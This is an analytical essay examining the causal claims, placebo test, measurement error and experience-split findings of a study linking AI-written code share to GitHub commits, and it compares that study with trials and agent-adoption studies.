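Daniotti et al. found that developers make more commits in quarters when AI writes more of their code. AI may well be part of the reason. But the developers chose when to use it, so Daniotti et al. cannot rule out that busy quarters bring both more AI use and more commits. Errors in measuring AI use lower the 3.6% estimate, while other influences probably raise it, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

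### What the fixed effects leave in

The fixed effects in the regression account for developers' stable traits and for general trends, but not for changes that affect one developer at a particular time.

Suppose a programmer starts a new job in April 2024 and moves from maintaining an old program to building a new one. Her commits rise from 100 a quarter to 150, because a new program grows quickly. Her AI share rises from 20% to 40%, because the new program needs many whole functions, which a chatbot can write. The two fixed effects adjust for each developer's stable traits and for changes shared by all developers in a quarter, so neither accounts for her new job. In the regression, her quarter counts as evidence that AI raises output, even if she would have made the same 150 commits without it.

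This is called confounding. A third factor, here the new job, changes both AI use and output. A hobby project, a final-year assignment or a switch from Java to Python could do the same. Output can also drive AI use directly, as when someone with a deadline and many functions to write turns to a chatbot.

Confounding can also make the estimate too low. A developer stuck on an unfamiliar problem may ask AI for more help and commit less that quarter. But overall it seems more likely to make the estimate too high, because the study detects AI only in new or almost entirely rewritten functions, and people write most of those when they are building something new.

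The checks on more demanding commits do not solve this problem. Someone who starts a project creates many files and imports many libraries, so both kinds of commit would rise even without AI. The problem is worse for the result on new library combinations, since starting a different kind of project is one of the main reasons to combine libraries in a new way.

If new projects produced the whole 3.6%, the association between AI use and output should probably also appear among early-career developers. They start jobs and projects too, and AI writes more of their code, but their AI use has no significant association with output. This is only moderate evidence against that explanation, because a new job may change a professional's public output more than a new assignment changes a student's.

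### From "not optimized" to "consequently"

The published version of *Who is using AI to code?* is less cautious about causation than the first version. The first version's discussion section described the design as "not optimized for identifying causal effects", despite the fixed effects and a placebo test. Even so, its abstract used causal language, saying that a move to 30% AI use "raises" quarterly commits.

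In the abstract of the published article, Daniotti et al. give an AI share of 29% and estimate that output "consequently increased by 3.6%". In the results section, they use the more accurate phrase "is associated with". The main text no longer includes the caveat about causal effects. The limitations they list there include the focus on open-source Python, the small number of countries, effects between co-workers and the lack of data on code quality, but not confounding.

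The published estimate still comes from comparing the same developers over time, so the stronger wording doesn't reflect a stronger design. The authors note in their introduction that randomised trials and natural experiments measure causal effects by design, but their study is neither. A natural experiment uses an outside event, such as a company giving a tool to one group before another, in place of random assignment.

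### The placebo test

A placebo test applies a method to a case where the true effect must be zero. If the test still finds an effect, the method is flawed. The first version of *Who is using AI to code?* reports a placebo test that repeats the analysis using only data from before 2022. Hardly anyone could have used AI to write code then, although GitHub offered a limited preview of Copilot from mid-2021. Humans wrote nearly all the code that the classifier labelled as AI-written in those years, so the detected AI share should not predict output.

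The appendix gives results for three outcomes. For commits, the coefficient is −0.108 with a standard error of 0.086, so the 95% confidence interval (the coefficient plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from −0.277 to 0.061.

| Outcome | Placebo coefficient (standard error) | 95% confidence interval | Coefficient for the full period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | −0.108 (0.086) | −0.277 to 0.061 | 0.073 |
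| Library combinations new to the user | 0.066 (0.045) | −0.022 to 0.154 | 0.108 |
| Libraries new to the whole dataset | −0.002 (0.019) | −0.039 to 0.035 | 0.018 |

All three intervals include zero, so the test shows no significant false effect, but it is too imprecise to rule out one large enough to matter. For commits, the interval ends at 0.061 and the full-period estimate is 0.073, so a false effect could account for as much as five-sixths of the estimate. For new library combinations, the full-period estimate of 0.108 lies well inside the interval, so mislabelled human code could in principle account for the entire result.

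Even for commits, the interval excludes 0.073 only narrowly, and it no longer does so after a common adjustment for having few groups. The authors grouped the data by quarter to calculate the standard error, and there are only twelve quarters from 2019 to 2021. The adjustment multiplies the standard error by 2.20 instead of 1.96, which widens the interval to between −0.297 and 0.081.

The placebo test also seems to differ from the regression it is meant to check. The main results table lists both developer and quarter effects, but the placebo table lists only quarter effects. The placebo regression for commits explains 21% of the variation in output, compared with 64% for the main one, a drop that would be expected if the placebo regression left out developer effects. If so, it measured whether people whose code looks AI-written commit more than other people, while the main regression measures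 whether a person commits more in quarters when their own code looks more AI-written.

The reported results also contain an error. The authors give p-values between 0.05 and 0.22 (a p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true effect is zero). A coefficient of −0.002 with a standard error of 0.019 would have a p-value of about 0.92, so either the table or the text must be wrong.

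Even a larger and better-matched placebo test could not show whether busy developers turn to AI, which is the most serious problem, because the tools did not yet exist in 2020. Such a test can show whether the classifier's mistakes are related to output, for instance because new projects contain a lot of standard code that resembles a language model's.

### Do people take up new tools when they are busy?

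Demirer and colleagues ran a different placebo test that does address this problem. Their study also uses GitHub data without random assignment, and they were concerned that developers adopt AI tools at the start of busy periods. They therefore applied their method to two tools that don't use AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run.

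Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a similar developer who had been active on the same date one year earlier. Even with this comparison, commits were 137% above their usual level in the first week after people subscribed to GitHub Pro, and 413% above it after people first used Docker. Most of the increase faded within about five weeks. By weeks 21 to 30, it had fallen to 14% for GitHub Pro, which they treat as no effect, and 23% for Docker, which may actually make developers more productive.

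These spikes suggest that people often take up a new tool just as they begin a burst of work. Daniotti et al. use quarters of about 13 weeks, so the first weeks after someone starts using AI make up much of that quarter's data. Early spikes also occur with AI tools that complete lines of code. Demirer and colleagues estimate that commits rose by 61% in the first ten weeks but by 36% in weeks 21 to 30, and warn that experimentation and busy periods may inflate the earlier figure.

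The two studies' percentages are not directly comparable because Demirer and colleagues measure how output changes after a developer adopts a tool, while Daniotti et al. measure how it changes with AI share, which can rise or fall many times after adoption. The spike at adoption therefore accounts for only part of the variation in the Complexity Science Hub data. But the 3.6% estimate is small, so a much weaker form of the same bias could produce a large part of it.

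### How measurement error pulls the estimate down

Attenuation bias works in the other direction. It pulls an estimated effect towards zero when the explanatory variable, here AI share, contains random error.

Suppose a developer uses AI for 29% of her functions all year. By chance, the classifier flags two of her eight functions in spring and four of eight in autumn. With the illustrative error rates used earlier, her measured share rises from 20% to 48%, but her commits stay the same because her habits have not changed. In the regression, this counts as a case where AI use more than doubled and output did not change. Many such cases make the estimated effect of AI on output too small.

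With only eight functions, this noise is large. For a true share of 29%, the standard error from sampling alone is:

√(0.29 × 0.71 / 8) = 0.16, or 16 percentage points

This would be the error even if the classifier never made a mistake. Its mistakes raise the figure to the 19 points given earlier.

The size of the bias depends on how the noise compares with real changes in AI use. In the simplest case:

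estimated effect = true effect × variance of true share / (variance of true share + variance of noise)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average. Suppose that developers' true AI shares typically move 20 percentage points above or below their own average, which gives a variance of 0.04. The noise in a window of eight functions has a variance of about 0.0365. The regression would then recover 0.04 / 0.0765, or about 52% of the true effect. If the true gain at a 29% AI share were 7%, the estimates would be:

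| Functions in the window | Standard error of the AI share | Part of the true effect recovered | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27 points | 35% | 2.5% |
| 8 | 19 points | 52% | 3.7% |
| 16 | 14 points | 69% | 4.8% |
| 32 | 10 points | 81% | 5.7% |

These numbers depend on the assumed 20 points. They don't account for the blurring that comes with wider windows, or for active developers filling several windows in a quarter, which reduces the noise. They show why estimates rise as the window widens, but they can't be used to correct the study's result.

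The authors found this pattern in their own data when they repeated the regression with windows of different widths, up to 20 functions, for the first version of *Who is using AI to code?*. They used only developers with enough functions to fill the widest window, so every estimate came from the same people. The estimated effects on commits and on new library combinations were larger with wider windows. In the published article, Daniotti et al. report that their estimates "increase substantially" when they correct for measurement error, so they call the published effects "likely lower bounds".

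Fixed effects make attenuation worse because they remove real differences in AI use but little of the chance error. If one developer always uses AI for about half of her code and another never uses it, the developer effect removes that difference. The quarter effect removes the general rise in AI use. Chance errors differ from person to person and quarter to quarter, so neither effect removes much of them, and they make up a larger part of the variation that is left. Zvi Griliches and Jerry Hausman analysed this problem in a 1986 article that Daniotti et al. cite.

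### Why 3.6% may not be a lower bound

Correcting for measurement error does nothing about confounding and can even make it worse. To see how, suppose that AI has no effect on output at all. One quarter in five, each developer works on a new project, makes twice as many commits and has AI write 8 percentage points more of the code. The regression would then find a false coefficient equal to:

extra log commits × extra AI share × fraction of busy quarters × fraction of other quarters / variance of measured AI share

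The logarithm of 2 is 0.693, and the variance of the measured share, including noise, is still 0.0765. The false coefficient is therefore 0.693 × 0.08 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.0765, or about 0.116. At a 29% AI share, that would look like a 3.4% gain, which is almost the whole published estimate.

Removing all the noise from the measured AI share would lower the variance to 0.04 and raise the false gain to 6.4%. The estimate would also rise as the window widened, just as it would if AI really increased output. The pattern in the study therefore shows that the measure of AI use is noisy, but not that the effect is causal.

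The 3.6% estimate is a lower bound only if measurement error lowers it by more than any confounding raises it. Nobody has measured which bias is larger. The published result is consistent with a true effect of 7% or one close to zero.

### How the numbers changed between versions

The authors submitted the paper to *Science* in June 2025 and released a revised version in November, while the journal was still reviewing it. *Science* accepted the paper on 29 December.

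| Version | Developers | US AI share at the end of 2024 | Extra commits at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 200,000 | 30.1% | 2.4% |
| November 2025 | 170,000 | 29% | 3.6% |
| Publication, January 2026 | 160,097 | 29% | 3.6% |

The number of developers probably fell between November and publication because the published version leaves out one year of samples from outside the United States. The published total includes six years of these samples, or 60,000 developers, while the appendix to the first version of *Who is using AI to code?* gives 70,000, which matches seven years. The difference of 10,000 is almost exactly the drop in the total. Leaving out a year of foreign samples would not affect the 3.6%, which comes only from US data. A news item from Corvinus University of Budapest, where Wachs works, still gave the older total of around 170,000 developers on 26 January 2026.

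The change between June and November is harder to explain, and Daniotti et al. do not discuss it in the main text of the published article. The June abstract mentions 200,000 developers, but that version's appendix mentions about 300,000 users with US locations and about 100,000 in the output regression. By publication, the number of functions had fallen by 84%, from 31 million to 5 million, and the number of commits by 61%. The larger fall in functions suggests that the authors became stricter about which functions to include, though they may also have removed commits for other reasons.

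Better measurement of AI share could have raised the estimated gain in commits, since cleaner data or a wider window would have reduced attenuation. But the estimate for new library combinations fell from 3.5% to 2.7%. Less noise in AI share should have raised both estimates, so the authors must have changed something else too, perhaps the sample or the way they counted combinations.

### Commentary and replication

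In the editor's summary of *Who is using AI to code?*, Ekeoma Uzogara treats the result as causal, writing that senior developers used AI "to increase their productivity". Uzogara also refers readers to Wu and Vasilescu's commentary on the study, which *Science* published as a Perspective.

Other researchers can test the causal claim further with the study's own data. One file in the replication archive, *Data from*, lists each developer's commits and AI share on each project in each quarter. They could use it to compare a developer's work on the same project over time, so that moving to a busier project would not count as an effect of AI. They could also compare developers on the same project in the same quarter, to account for the burst of work that often comes early in a project's life.

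The archive also contains each developer's AI share in earlier quarters, which researchers could use to check whether AI use rises before output does or only at the same time. A causal effect would be more plausible if AI use rose first, though a developer might still take up AI to prepare for an upcoming project. If commits usually rose first, that would suggest that busy developers turn to AI.

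## Who gets the gain?

The whole 3.6% gain comes from experienced developers. Daniotti et al. estimate that senior-level developers make 6.2% more commits per quarter at a 29% AI share, and find no statistically significant change among early-career developers. Likewise, only senior-level developers explored more new libraries and combinations. They conclude that AI may be widening the gap between the two groups, though the first version of the study had suggested the opposite.

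### Where is the line between the groups?

For senior-level developers, each 10-percentage-point increase in AI share is associated with about 2.1% more commits. A senior-level developer who would make 100 commits in a quarter without AI would make about 106 at a 29% AI share.

The article's main text does not define how many years on GitHub make a developer senior-level. The replication archive, *Data from*, lists experience as a continuous variable, and its file guide gives no cutoff. A developer with five years on GitHub could therefore belong to either group. The main text also doesn't explain how the study treats developers who cross the cutoff partway through, and there may be many of them. Someone who joined GitHub in early 2019 was a newcomer when the data began and had been there almost six years when the data ended.

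The choice of tenure cutoff matters because a result found at three years might weaken or disappear at eight. Other researchers can use the archive to check this, either by trying several cutoffs or by modeling the effect of AI as changing gradually with tenure.

### "No significant effect" is not "no effect"

The 95% confidence interval for early-career developers includes zero, so their true gain could be zero or any other value in the interval. "No statistically significant effect" would be a correct description whether the interval ran from −0.5% to 1.5% or from −3% to 9%. In the first case, early-career developers would gain little at most, but in the second they might gain more than their senior colleagues.

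A related mistake is to conclude that two groups differ because one result is significant and the other isn't. Suppose that both groups count equally in the 3.6% average. The early-career estimate would then have to be about 1.0%, since 6.2 and 1.0 average to 3.6. The table shows what that would mean with two different levels of precision, both made up:

| Standard error in each group | Senior-level gain (95% interval) | Early-career gain (95% interval) | Difference (95% interval) |
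|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 points | 6.2% (2.3 to 10.1) | 1.0% (−2.9 to 4.9) | 5.2 points (−0.3 to 10.7) |
| 0.6 points | 6.2% (5.0 to 7.4) | 1.0% (−0.2 to 2.2) | 5.2 points (3.5 to 6.9) |

In both rows, the gain is statistically significant for senior-level developers but not for early-career developers. Only the second row shows that the groups differ. In the first row, the interval for the difference includes zero because it reflects the uncertainty in both estimates.

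Daniotti et al. show the real intervals as error bars in a chart, but the main text gives no numbers for them and reports no direct test of the difference. Such a test needs only one more term in the regression:

log(commits + 1) = β × AI share + δ × AI share × senior-level + developer effect + quarter effect + error

The variable "senior-level" is 1 for senior-level developers and 0 for early-career ones. β is the effect for early-career developers, and δ (delta) is how much larger the effect is for senior-level ones. The effects differ significantly if the interval for δ excludes zero.

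The second row of the table is probably closer to the truth. In the first version of the study, the standard error for all developers is about 0.4 percentage points at a 29% AI share. Splitting the sample in half would raise it to about 0.6. The published study uses fewer functions and calculates its standard errors differently, so its estimates may be less precise. But with an early-career estimate of 1.0%, the difference between the groups would stay significant until the standard error in each reached nearly 1.9 points, about three times the 0.6 figure. The two groups probably differ in how closely their commits follow their AI use, but the reason is much less clear.

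### The authors' explanation

Daniotti et al. suggest that experienced developers make better use of AI across a wider range of tasks. For instance, they are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes. *AI Writes Nearly One-Third of New Software Code*, a statement from Neffke's university, IT:U in Linz, also mentions the experience needed to evaluate AI suggestions and fit them into a program.

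AI can save a senior developer more time than a beginner, even though the beginner takes longer to write code by hand, because somebody still has to check the result. Suppose a function takes a senior developer 20 minutes to write by hand and a beginner 40, and a chatbot can write it in one minute. If the senior developer needs eight minutes to read it and correct a mistake, AI saves 11 minutes. If the beginner needs 25 minutes to understand the function, misses the mistake and later spends 15 minutes looking for it, AI saves nothing.

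This is plausible, but the study has no data on how long anyone spent checking code or how many mistakes they caught. Commit counts are also a poor test, because later repairs increase them. A better test would track how often developers have to fix or remove their AI-written functions, relative to the functions they write by hand. If the explanation is right, this relative rate should be higher for early-career developers than for senior-level ones.

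Daniotti et al. cite a study by Manuel Hoffmann and colleagues of open-source developers who received GitHub Copilot, which supports a somewhat different explanation. In GitHub's *Inside the research*, an interview with two of the study's authors, Hoffmann explains that these developers did more coding and less project management, and that the effect was strongest in the first year. That could raise senior developers' commits even if they were no better than beginners at checking AI code. People who run projects can move hours from answering questions and sorting bug reports to programming, while beginners spend little time on those tasks to begin with.

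If this is the main reason for the split, the 6.2% increase in commits overstates what senior developers gain, because some of the new code replaces other useful work. Researchers could test this explanation with GitHub's records of reviews and discussions. If it is right, senior developers' comments and reviews should fall in the quarters when their AI share rises, and commits should increase most among people who used to do the most coordination.

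### Gains that commits would miss

Early-career developers may benefit from AI in ways that don't add commits, most simply by saving time. A student may stop when an assignment is finished, while a professional with more work waiting is more likely to use the saved time to write more code. If beginners save time, similar small projects should take them fewer days from first commit to last when AI writes more of the code.

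Newcomers might also produce better work. Ye (2025), in *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, studied developers on the open-source projects of US public companies, using the launch of GitHub Copilot as a natural experiment. Senior developers became more productive at coding, which agrees with the Complexity Science Hub result, while junior developers created more valuable projects. Ye suggests that juniors put their effort into more creative work because they need to impress employers, and writing ordinary code is less impressive now that AI can do it. A commit count would miss most of that benefit. But the juniors Ye studied worked on company projects, while many of the newcomers in the GitHub sample are probably students or hobbyists with different reasons to publish code.

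Learning is a third possibility, but the evidence for it is less encouraging. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which programmers worked with Trio, a Python library new to them. One group had an AI assistant that could see their code and produce the correct answer on request. According to Anthropic, participants had 35 minutes for the task and then took a 25-minute quiz without AI, which tested skills such as finding errors in code. The AI group did worse on the quiz.

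A single session cannot show what happens over a year, and a beginner who asks a chatbot for explanations may learn more than one who only asks for code. Still, the trial makes it harder to argue that newcomers who don't produce more with AI are learning faster instead. The GitHub data allow a longer test. If beginners learn from AI, those who used it more in one year should produce more in the next, even in quarters when they use it little.

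### Is the early-career effect harder to detect?

Some of the split could come from how the study measures AI use. Random errors in AI share pull estimates towards zero, more strongly when a person's true share changes little. Many senior-level developers went from using no AI to using it a lot during the study. Someone who joined GitHub in 2023 has had ChatGPT from the start, so their AI use may vary much less from quarter to quarter.

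This could have a large effect. Suppose AI raises everyone's output by 11.9% at a 29% share, and the noise in a window of eight functions is the same for both groups. If senior-level developers' true shares typically move 20 percentage points around their own average, the estimated gain would be 6.2%. If early-career developers' shares move only 10 points, their estimated gain would be about 2.5%. More than half of the gap between the groups would then come from measurement error. But this alone would not bring the early-career estimate down to zero, and the 10 points are a guess. Repeating both regressions with wider windows, which contain less noise, would test this directly. If noise explains the split, the early-career estimate should rise proportionally more than the senior-level one.

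The senior-level estimate may also be too high. If experienced developers rework AI code so much that the classifier detects only 71% of it, instead of 95%, a true rise of 29 points in their AI share would be measured as a rise of about 21. The regression would then attribute the whole increase in output to the smaller rise. Correcting for this would lower the estimated gain from 6.2% to about 4.5%.

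AI could also be leading newcomers to try more new libraries without the estimate showing it. Someone who has just joined has no record of using any library, so almost everything they import in the first few quarters counts as new. The number drops quickly as they settle on their usual tools. If their AI use grows over the same months, the regression will tend to link more AI with fewer new libraries. The quarter effect does not remove this drop, because it follows each person's own starting date. Comparing developers who are equally far from their first commit would largely solve the problem.

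Senior-level and early-career developers may also work on different kinds of projects. A new project can raise both AI use and commits, and the effect is probably larger for a senior developer's large program than for a beginner's small exercises. Part of the split could therefore come from stronger confounding among senior developers. Researchers could use the archive's project data to compare the two groups on projects of similar size, or on the same project. If the split disappears, experience probably doesn't cause it.

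### From narrowing the gap to widening it

In the first version of the study, from June 2025, the authors wrote that heavier AI use by novices would, other things equal, narrow the productivity gap. That version estimated a single effect of AI use on commits for all developers, so those who used AI most would gain most. By its figures, newcomers with an AI share of 41% would make 3.0% more commits and veterans with a share of 28% would make 2.0% more.

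By November 2025, the authors had added separate estimates by experience, and these reversed the conclusion. The earlier conclusion had assumed that other things were equal, but the effect of AI differed with experience. The published figures imply that the longest-standing users gain about 5.8% at their AI share of 27%. If the early-career effect is zero, newcomers gain nothing, however much AI they use.

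The new conclusion, that AI widens the gap, doesn't require newcomers to gain exactly nothing. Because their AI share is 37%, a gain of about 4.5% at a 29% share would be enough for them to match the veterans' 5.8%. With any smaller gain, the veterans would pull ahead in percentage terms. In the first row of the table above, the early-career interval reaches 4.9%, so AI might be narrowing the gap. In the second row it stops at 2.2%, well below 4.5%. The case for a widening gap therefore depends on the upper end of an interval that the main text does not report.

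The gap here is in the number of commits, and the study doesn't measure skill or income. A beginner who commits no more code than before may be learning quickly or not at all, and these two cases would affect the skill gap very differently.

The authors express different degrees of confidence that AI widens skill gaps. In the article's short abstract, they warn that the result "may widen skill gaps". In the longer abstract in the print edition of *Who is using AI to code?*, they conclude that AI "appears to be widening them". In the replication archive's abstract, they write without qualification: "This widens, rather than closes, the skill gap." Wachs likewise says in Corvinus University of Budapest's *Generative AI gives seasoned developers the edge* (2026) that "the gap is widening, not closing".

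The press releases also present a statistically non-significant result as a small effect. "Beginners hardly benefit at all," Daniotti says in the Complexity Science Hub release, and Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* repeats the quotation. IT:U calls the benefits for novices "negligible". These statements would be fair if the interval for early-career developers were narrow and close to zero, but a lack of statistical significance does not establish that.

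The result for senior developers also changes in the retelling. The article uses its regression to predict that a 29% AI share "would imply" 6.2% more commits for them. Corvinus University of Budapest says they "were able to raise" their output by that amount, as if the developers had already achieved the increase.

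## Why do other studies find larger effects?

Other studies of AI coding tools report gains from about 6% to more than 100%, compared with the 3.6% that Daniotti et al. estimate. Much of the gap arises because the studies measure different things. Trials measure how long a single task takes, while the GitHub study counts commits over a whole quarter. Many studies estimate the effect of getting a tool, while the GitHub study estimates the effect of having AI write a given share of the code. The largest gains come from coding agents, which became widespread only after the period covered by the GitHub study.

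### The earlier estimates

The best-known early result comes from a laboratory trial of GitHub Copilot, which at the time only suggested code as a developer typed. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Sida Peng and colleagues asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as they could, and gave a randomly chosen group Copilot. That group averaged 71 minutes and the others 161, so Copilot cut the time by about 56%. Daniotti and his co-authors use a figure of 55% for this reduction in the first version of *Who is using AI to code?*.

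Writing a simple web server is close to an ideal task for a language model, because public code contains so many examples. Elise Paradis and colleagues (2025) tested a task closer to everyday work in *How Much Does AI Impact Development Speed?*, a randomised trial with 96 Google engineers. Those with AI features spent about 21% less time on a complex task of the kind found at large companies, though the margin of error was wide.

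Song, Agarwal and Wen (2024) studied real projects in *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*. Copilot reached open-source projects at different times, which created a natural experiment. They counted merged pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes that have been accepted into a project, usually after other developers have reviewed them. Access to Copilot raised the number merged by about 6%.

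Not every study finds a larger gain than 3.6%. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, AI slowed experienced developers down.

### Less time or more output?

Converting the trial results from time saved into output makes the gap with the GitHub study even wider. If a task that took 100 minutes now takes 45, a 55% cut, a developer who works the same hours can finish 100 / 45 = 2.22 times as many tasks, or 122% more. The Google result of 21% less time would mean about 27% more tasks.

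But these conversions assume that developers do nothing except the task in the trial. During a quarter, they also read other people's code, discuss designs, answer bug reports and sit in meetings. If a developer spends 40% of their working time writing code, a tool that cuts coding time by 21% saves only 8.4% of their total working time.

Daniotti et al. concede that task completion time is "arguably a more relevant quantity to track than commit volumes". But a commit count covers everything a developer publishes, including tasks where AI didn't help, whereas in a trial the researchers choose the task.

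The earlier estimates are closer to 3.6% when the outcome is similar. The first version of *Who is using AI to code?* cites the 6% estimate for merged pull requests and two estimates for commits, 5.5% from the study by Hoffmann and colleagues and 13.6% from field experiments by Cui and colleagues.

### Rescaling a trial to a 29% AI share

The earlier studies also treat use differently from the GitHub study. Song and colleagues estimate the effect of access to Copilot, however much developers then use it. If access raised the AI share in their projects by 15 percentage points, the 6% gain they found would correspond to about 12% at a share of 29%, and the gap between the two studies would be larger than the difference between their headline numbers. If access raised the share by 48 points, the two results would agree.

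To compare the trials with their own result, the authors multiply each trial's effect by the national AI share. The first version of *Who is using AI to code?* uses a share of 30%:

- Google trial: 0.30 × 21% = 6.3%
- laboratory trial: 0.30 × 55% = 16.5%

The authors then average these two numbers with the unscaled 26% from Cui and colleagues and get about 16%. If they had scaled all three, the average would have been about 10%.

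In the published article, Daniotti et al. give a range of 6.0% to 15.7% at a 29% share, which they describe as an average across studies. Multiplying 21% and 55% by 0.285, which rounds to 29%, gives the two ends of the range. The range therefore seems to use the Google trial's 21% and the laboratory trial's 55% without averaging them.

The multiplication assumes that AI wrote all the code for participants who had it and none for those who didn't, which is unlikely in either trial. If AI wrote 60% of the code for participants who had it in the Google trial, the 21% saving came from a 60% share, and the estimated saving for a 29% share would be about 10% instead of 6%.

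It also assumes that the time saved is proportional to the number of functions that AI writes. But functions differ a lot in how long they take. Suppose a developer has ten functions to write. Three are routine and take ten minutes each, and seven are hard and take an hour each, for a total of 450 minutes. Suppose also that AI saves 55% of the time on any function it writes:

| Functions that AI writes | AI share | Time saved | Saving as part of the total |
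|---|---|---|---|
| The three routine ones | 30% | 16.5 minutes | 3.7% |
| Three of the hard ones | 30% | 99 minutes | 22% |

Proportional scaling gives 16.5% in both cases. In 2023 and 2024, developers probably gave AI more of the routine functions, because models then made more mistakes on hard ones. If so, the rescaled trial results are too high for those years.

The rescaled figures also cover only coding time. If coding takes up 40% of working time, saving 6.0% to 15.7% of coding time would save 2.4% to 6.3% of all working time, enough for about 2.5% to 6.7% more output. The GitHub estimate of 3.6% is within that range. The 40% is only an illustration, but for any realistic figure, the gap between the trials and the GitHub study is much smaller than the gap between 55% and 3.6%.

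### How far do the authors' explanations go?

Daniotti et al. consider three reasons why their estimate is smaller than those of other studies: measurement error, different populations and threshold effects. They think measurement error is the most promising explanation.

Measurement error could account for the lower end of the trial range. A true gain of 6.0% would appear as 3.6% if the regression recovered 60% of the effect. Given the noise in a window of eight functions, that would happen if developers' true AI shares typically moved about 23 percentage points around their own average, which is plausible. For a true gain of 15.7% to appear as 3.6%, the regression would have to recover only 23% of the effect, and true shares would have to move by only about 10 points. That seems too little for a period in which many people went from no AI to heavy use. If confounding also raises the estimate,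 measurement error would have to shrink the effect even more.

The second explanation is that the studies cover different people. In the GitHub data only senior-level developers gain, so a study with more of them would find a larger average effect. But even the senior-level estimate of 6.2% barely reaches the bottom of the trial range. Daniotti et al. also mention "complier samples". Compliers are people who use a tool if they get access to it and don't otherwise. Some studies estimate the effect only for compliers, who may gain more than average because people tend to take up tools that suit their work. The regression on GitHub data includes everyone whose AI share changed, including people who used a chatbot a few times and gained nothing.

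If AI helped only developers who use it for a large part of their code, the many light users would lower the GitHub average. Daniotti et al. found little evidence of such a threshold, but their measure of AI use would make one hard to see. Suppose output rises only when AI writes more than 50% of a developer's code. With the illustrative error rates used earlier, a developer whose true share is 60% would be measured below 50% in about four windows out of ten. The regression would therefore place many developers on the wrong side of the threshold, and a sudden jump in output would look like a gradual rise.

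A fourth explanation is that the classifier misses AI help that doesn't produce whole functions. The trials include the gains from such help, because they compare people with the tool to people without it.

### Three generations of tools

The largest estimates come from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the study of more than 100,000 developers by Demirer and colleagues. They divide AI coding tools into three generations:

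- **Autocomplete** suggests code while the developer types. GitHub launched Copilot in this form in June 2022.
- **Interactive agents** edit several files, run the program and correct their own errors while the developer watches. Examples are Claude Code and Copilot's agent mode, both from February 2025.
- **Autonomous agents** take a whole task, such as fixing a reported bug, and return a finished pull request. OpenAI's Codex and a second Copilot agent did this from May 2025.

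They do not study chatbots separately, although chatbots were among the main AI tools for programmers in 2023 and 2024.

Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub activity with internal Microsoft records of Copilot subscriptions and use to find out when each developer adopted a tool. Other tools leave public traces. Claude Code reads instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, so the date of a developer's first change to such a file shows roughly when they started using the tool. Codex adds a recognisable label to its work. This approach avoids classification errors because it needs no classifier, but it shows only when somebody started using a tool, not how much of the code the tool then wrote.

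Their method is a matched event study, which follows output before and after an event and compares it with the output of a similar person who did not experience the event:

1. For each adopter, the researchers looked for developers who had been active on GitHub at the same time one year earlier and had never adopted any of the tools.
2. From these, they chose the one whose number of commits in the preceding 11 weeks was closest to the adopter's.
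3. They divided each person's weekly output by that person's own average over those 11 weeks.
4. They subtracted the match's result from the adopter's, week by week, for 30 weeks after adoption.

Suppose an adopter goes from 4 commits a week to 6, or 1.5 times the earlier average, while the match goes from 5 to 5.5, or 1.1 times. The difference is 0.4, so the estimated effect for this pair is 40%. The study averages these percentages over all pairs.

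The matches come from the year before because developers who seem not to use AI in 2025 may be using it privately. But this means any other change on GitHub between the two years can affect the estimate.

### What the 180% consists of

In weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, commits were 36% higher with autocomplete and 109% higher with interactive agents. Autonomous agents made additional commits equal to 34% of a developer's earlier output. Demirer and colleagues add these numbers and round the running totals to 40%, 140% and 180%.

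The total of 180% adds up effects measured on different groups of people. The autocomplete figure comes from about 14,000 developers who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, and the other two come from people who adopted agents in 2025. The 2022 group was also more active, making about 18 commits a week before adoption, compared with 6 for the agent users. If the agent users already had autocomplete, multiplying the effects would be more accurate than adding them, and would give a total of about 230%. But less active developers tended to have larger percentage gains, so the agent effects might have been smaller for the 2022 group.

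The effect also varies by tool. Commits rose by 199% after people adopted Claude Code, by 94% with Codex in interactive use and by 43% with Copilot's interactive agent. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether Claude Code was the better tool or its users would have gained more from any tool.

### From commits to finished software

The gains shrink towards the end of the production process. The table shows the increases in weeks 21 to 30:

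| Outcome | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not estimated |

The 30% total for releases is the sum of the first two columns. The study gives no figure for autonomous agents because they cannot publish a release themselves. The fair comparison is therefore with the 145% increase in commits from the same two generations, which is still much larger. The releases row also covers only developers who had worked on a project with a release in the weeks before adoption, about a quarter of the autocomplete group.

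Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model of bottlenecks. Each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to build. If AI multiplies the code but nobody has more time to review it, most of the extra code waits. The model has two parameters:

- **θ (theta)** measures how strongly a stage responds to the one before. At θ = 0.75, 1% more input from the previous stage raises output by about 0.75%.
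- **σ (sigma)** is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra input from the previous stage can replace human effort. At 1 or above, unlimited code would eventually mean unlimited output. Below 1, human effort sets a ceiling.

If a stage's output is multiplied by *A*, the next stage's output is multiplied by:

[θ × *A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Putting that into the formula gives (0.75 × 3.28^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3) = 1.54, or 54% more files. Putting 1.54 back in gives 30% more commits, and repeating the step eventually gives about 9% more releases.

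With these parameters, the 228% increase in code that the researchers observed would raise releases by 9.1%, and even an infinite supply of code would raise them by only 9.5%. Almost any further gain in releases would have to come from AI that helps at the later stages. Interactive agents apparently do this, because files, commits and pull requests all rose much more than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code.

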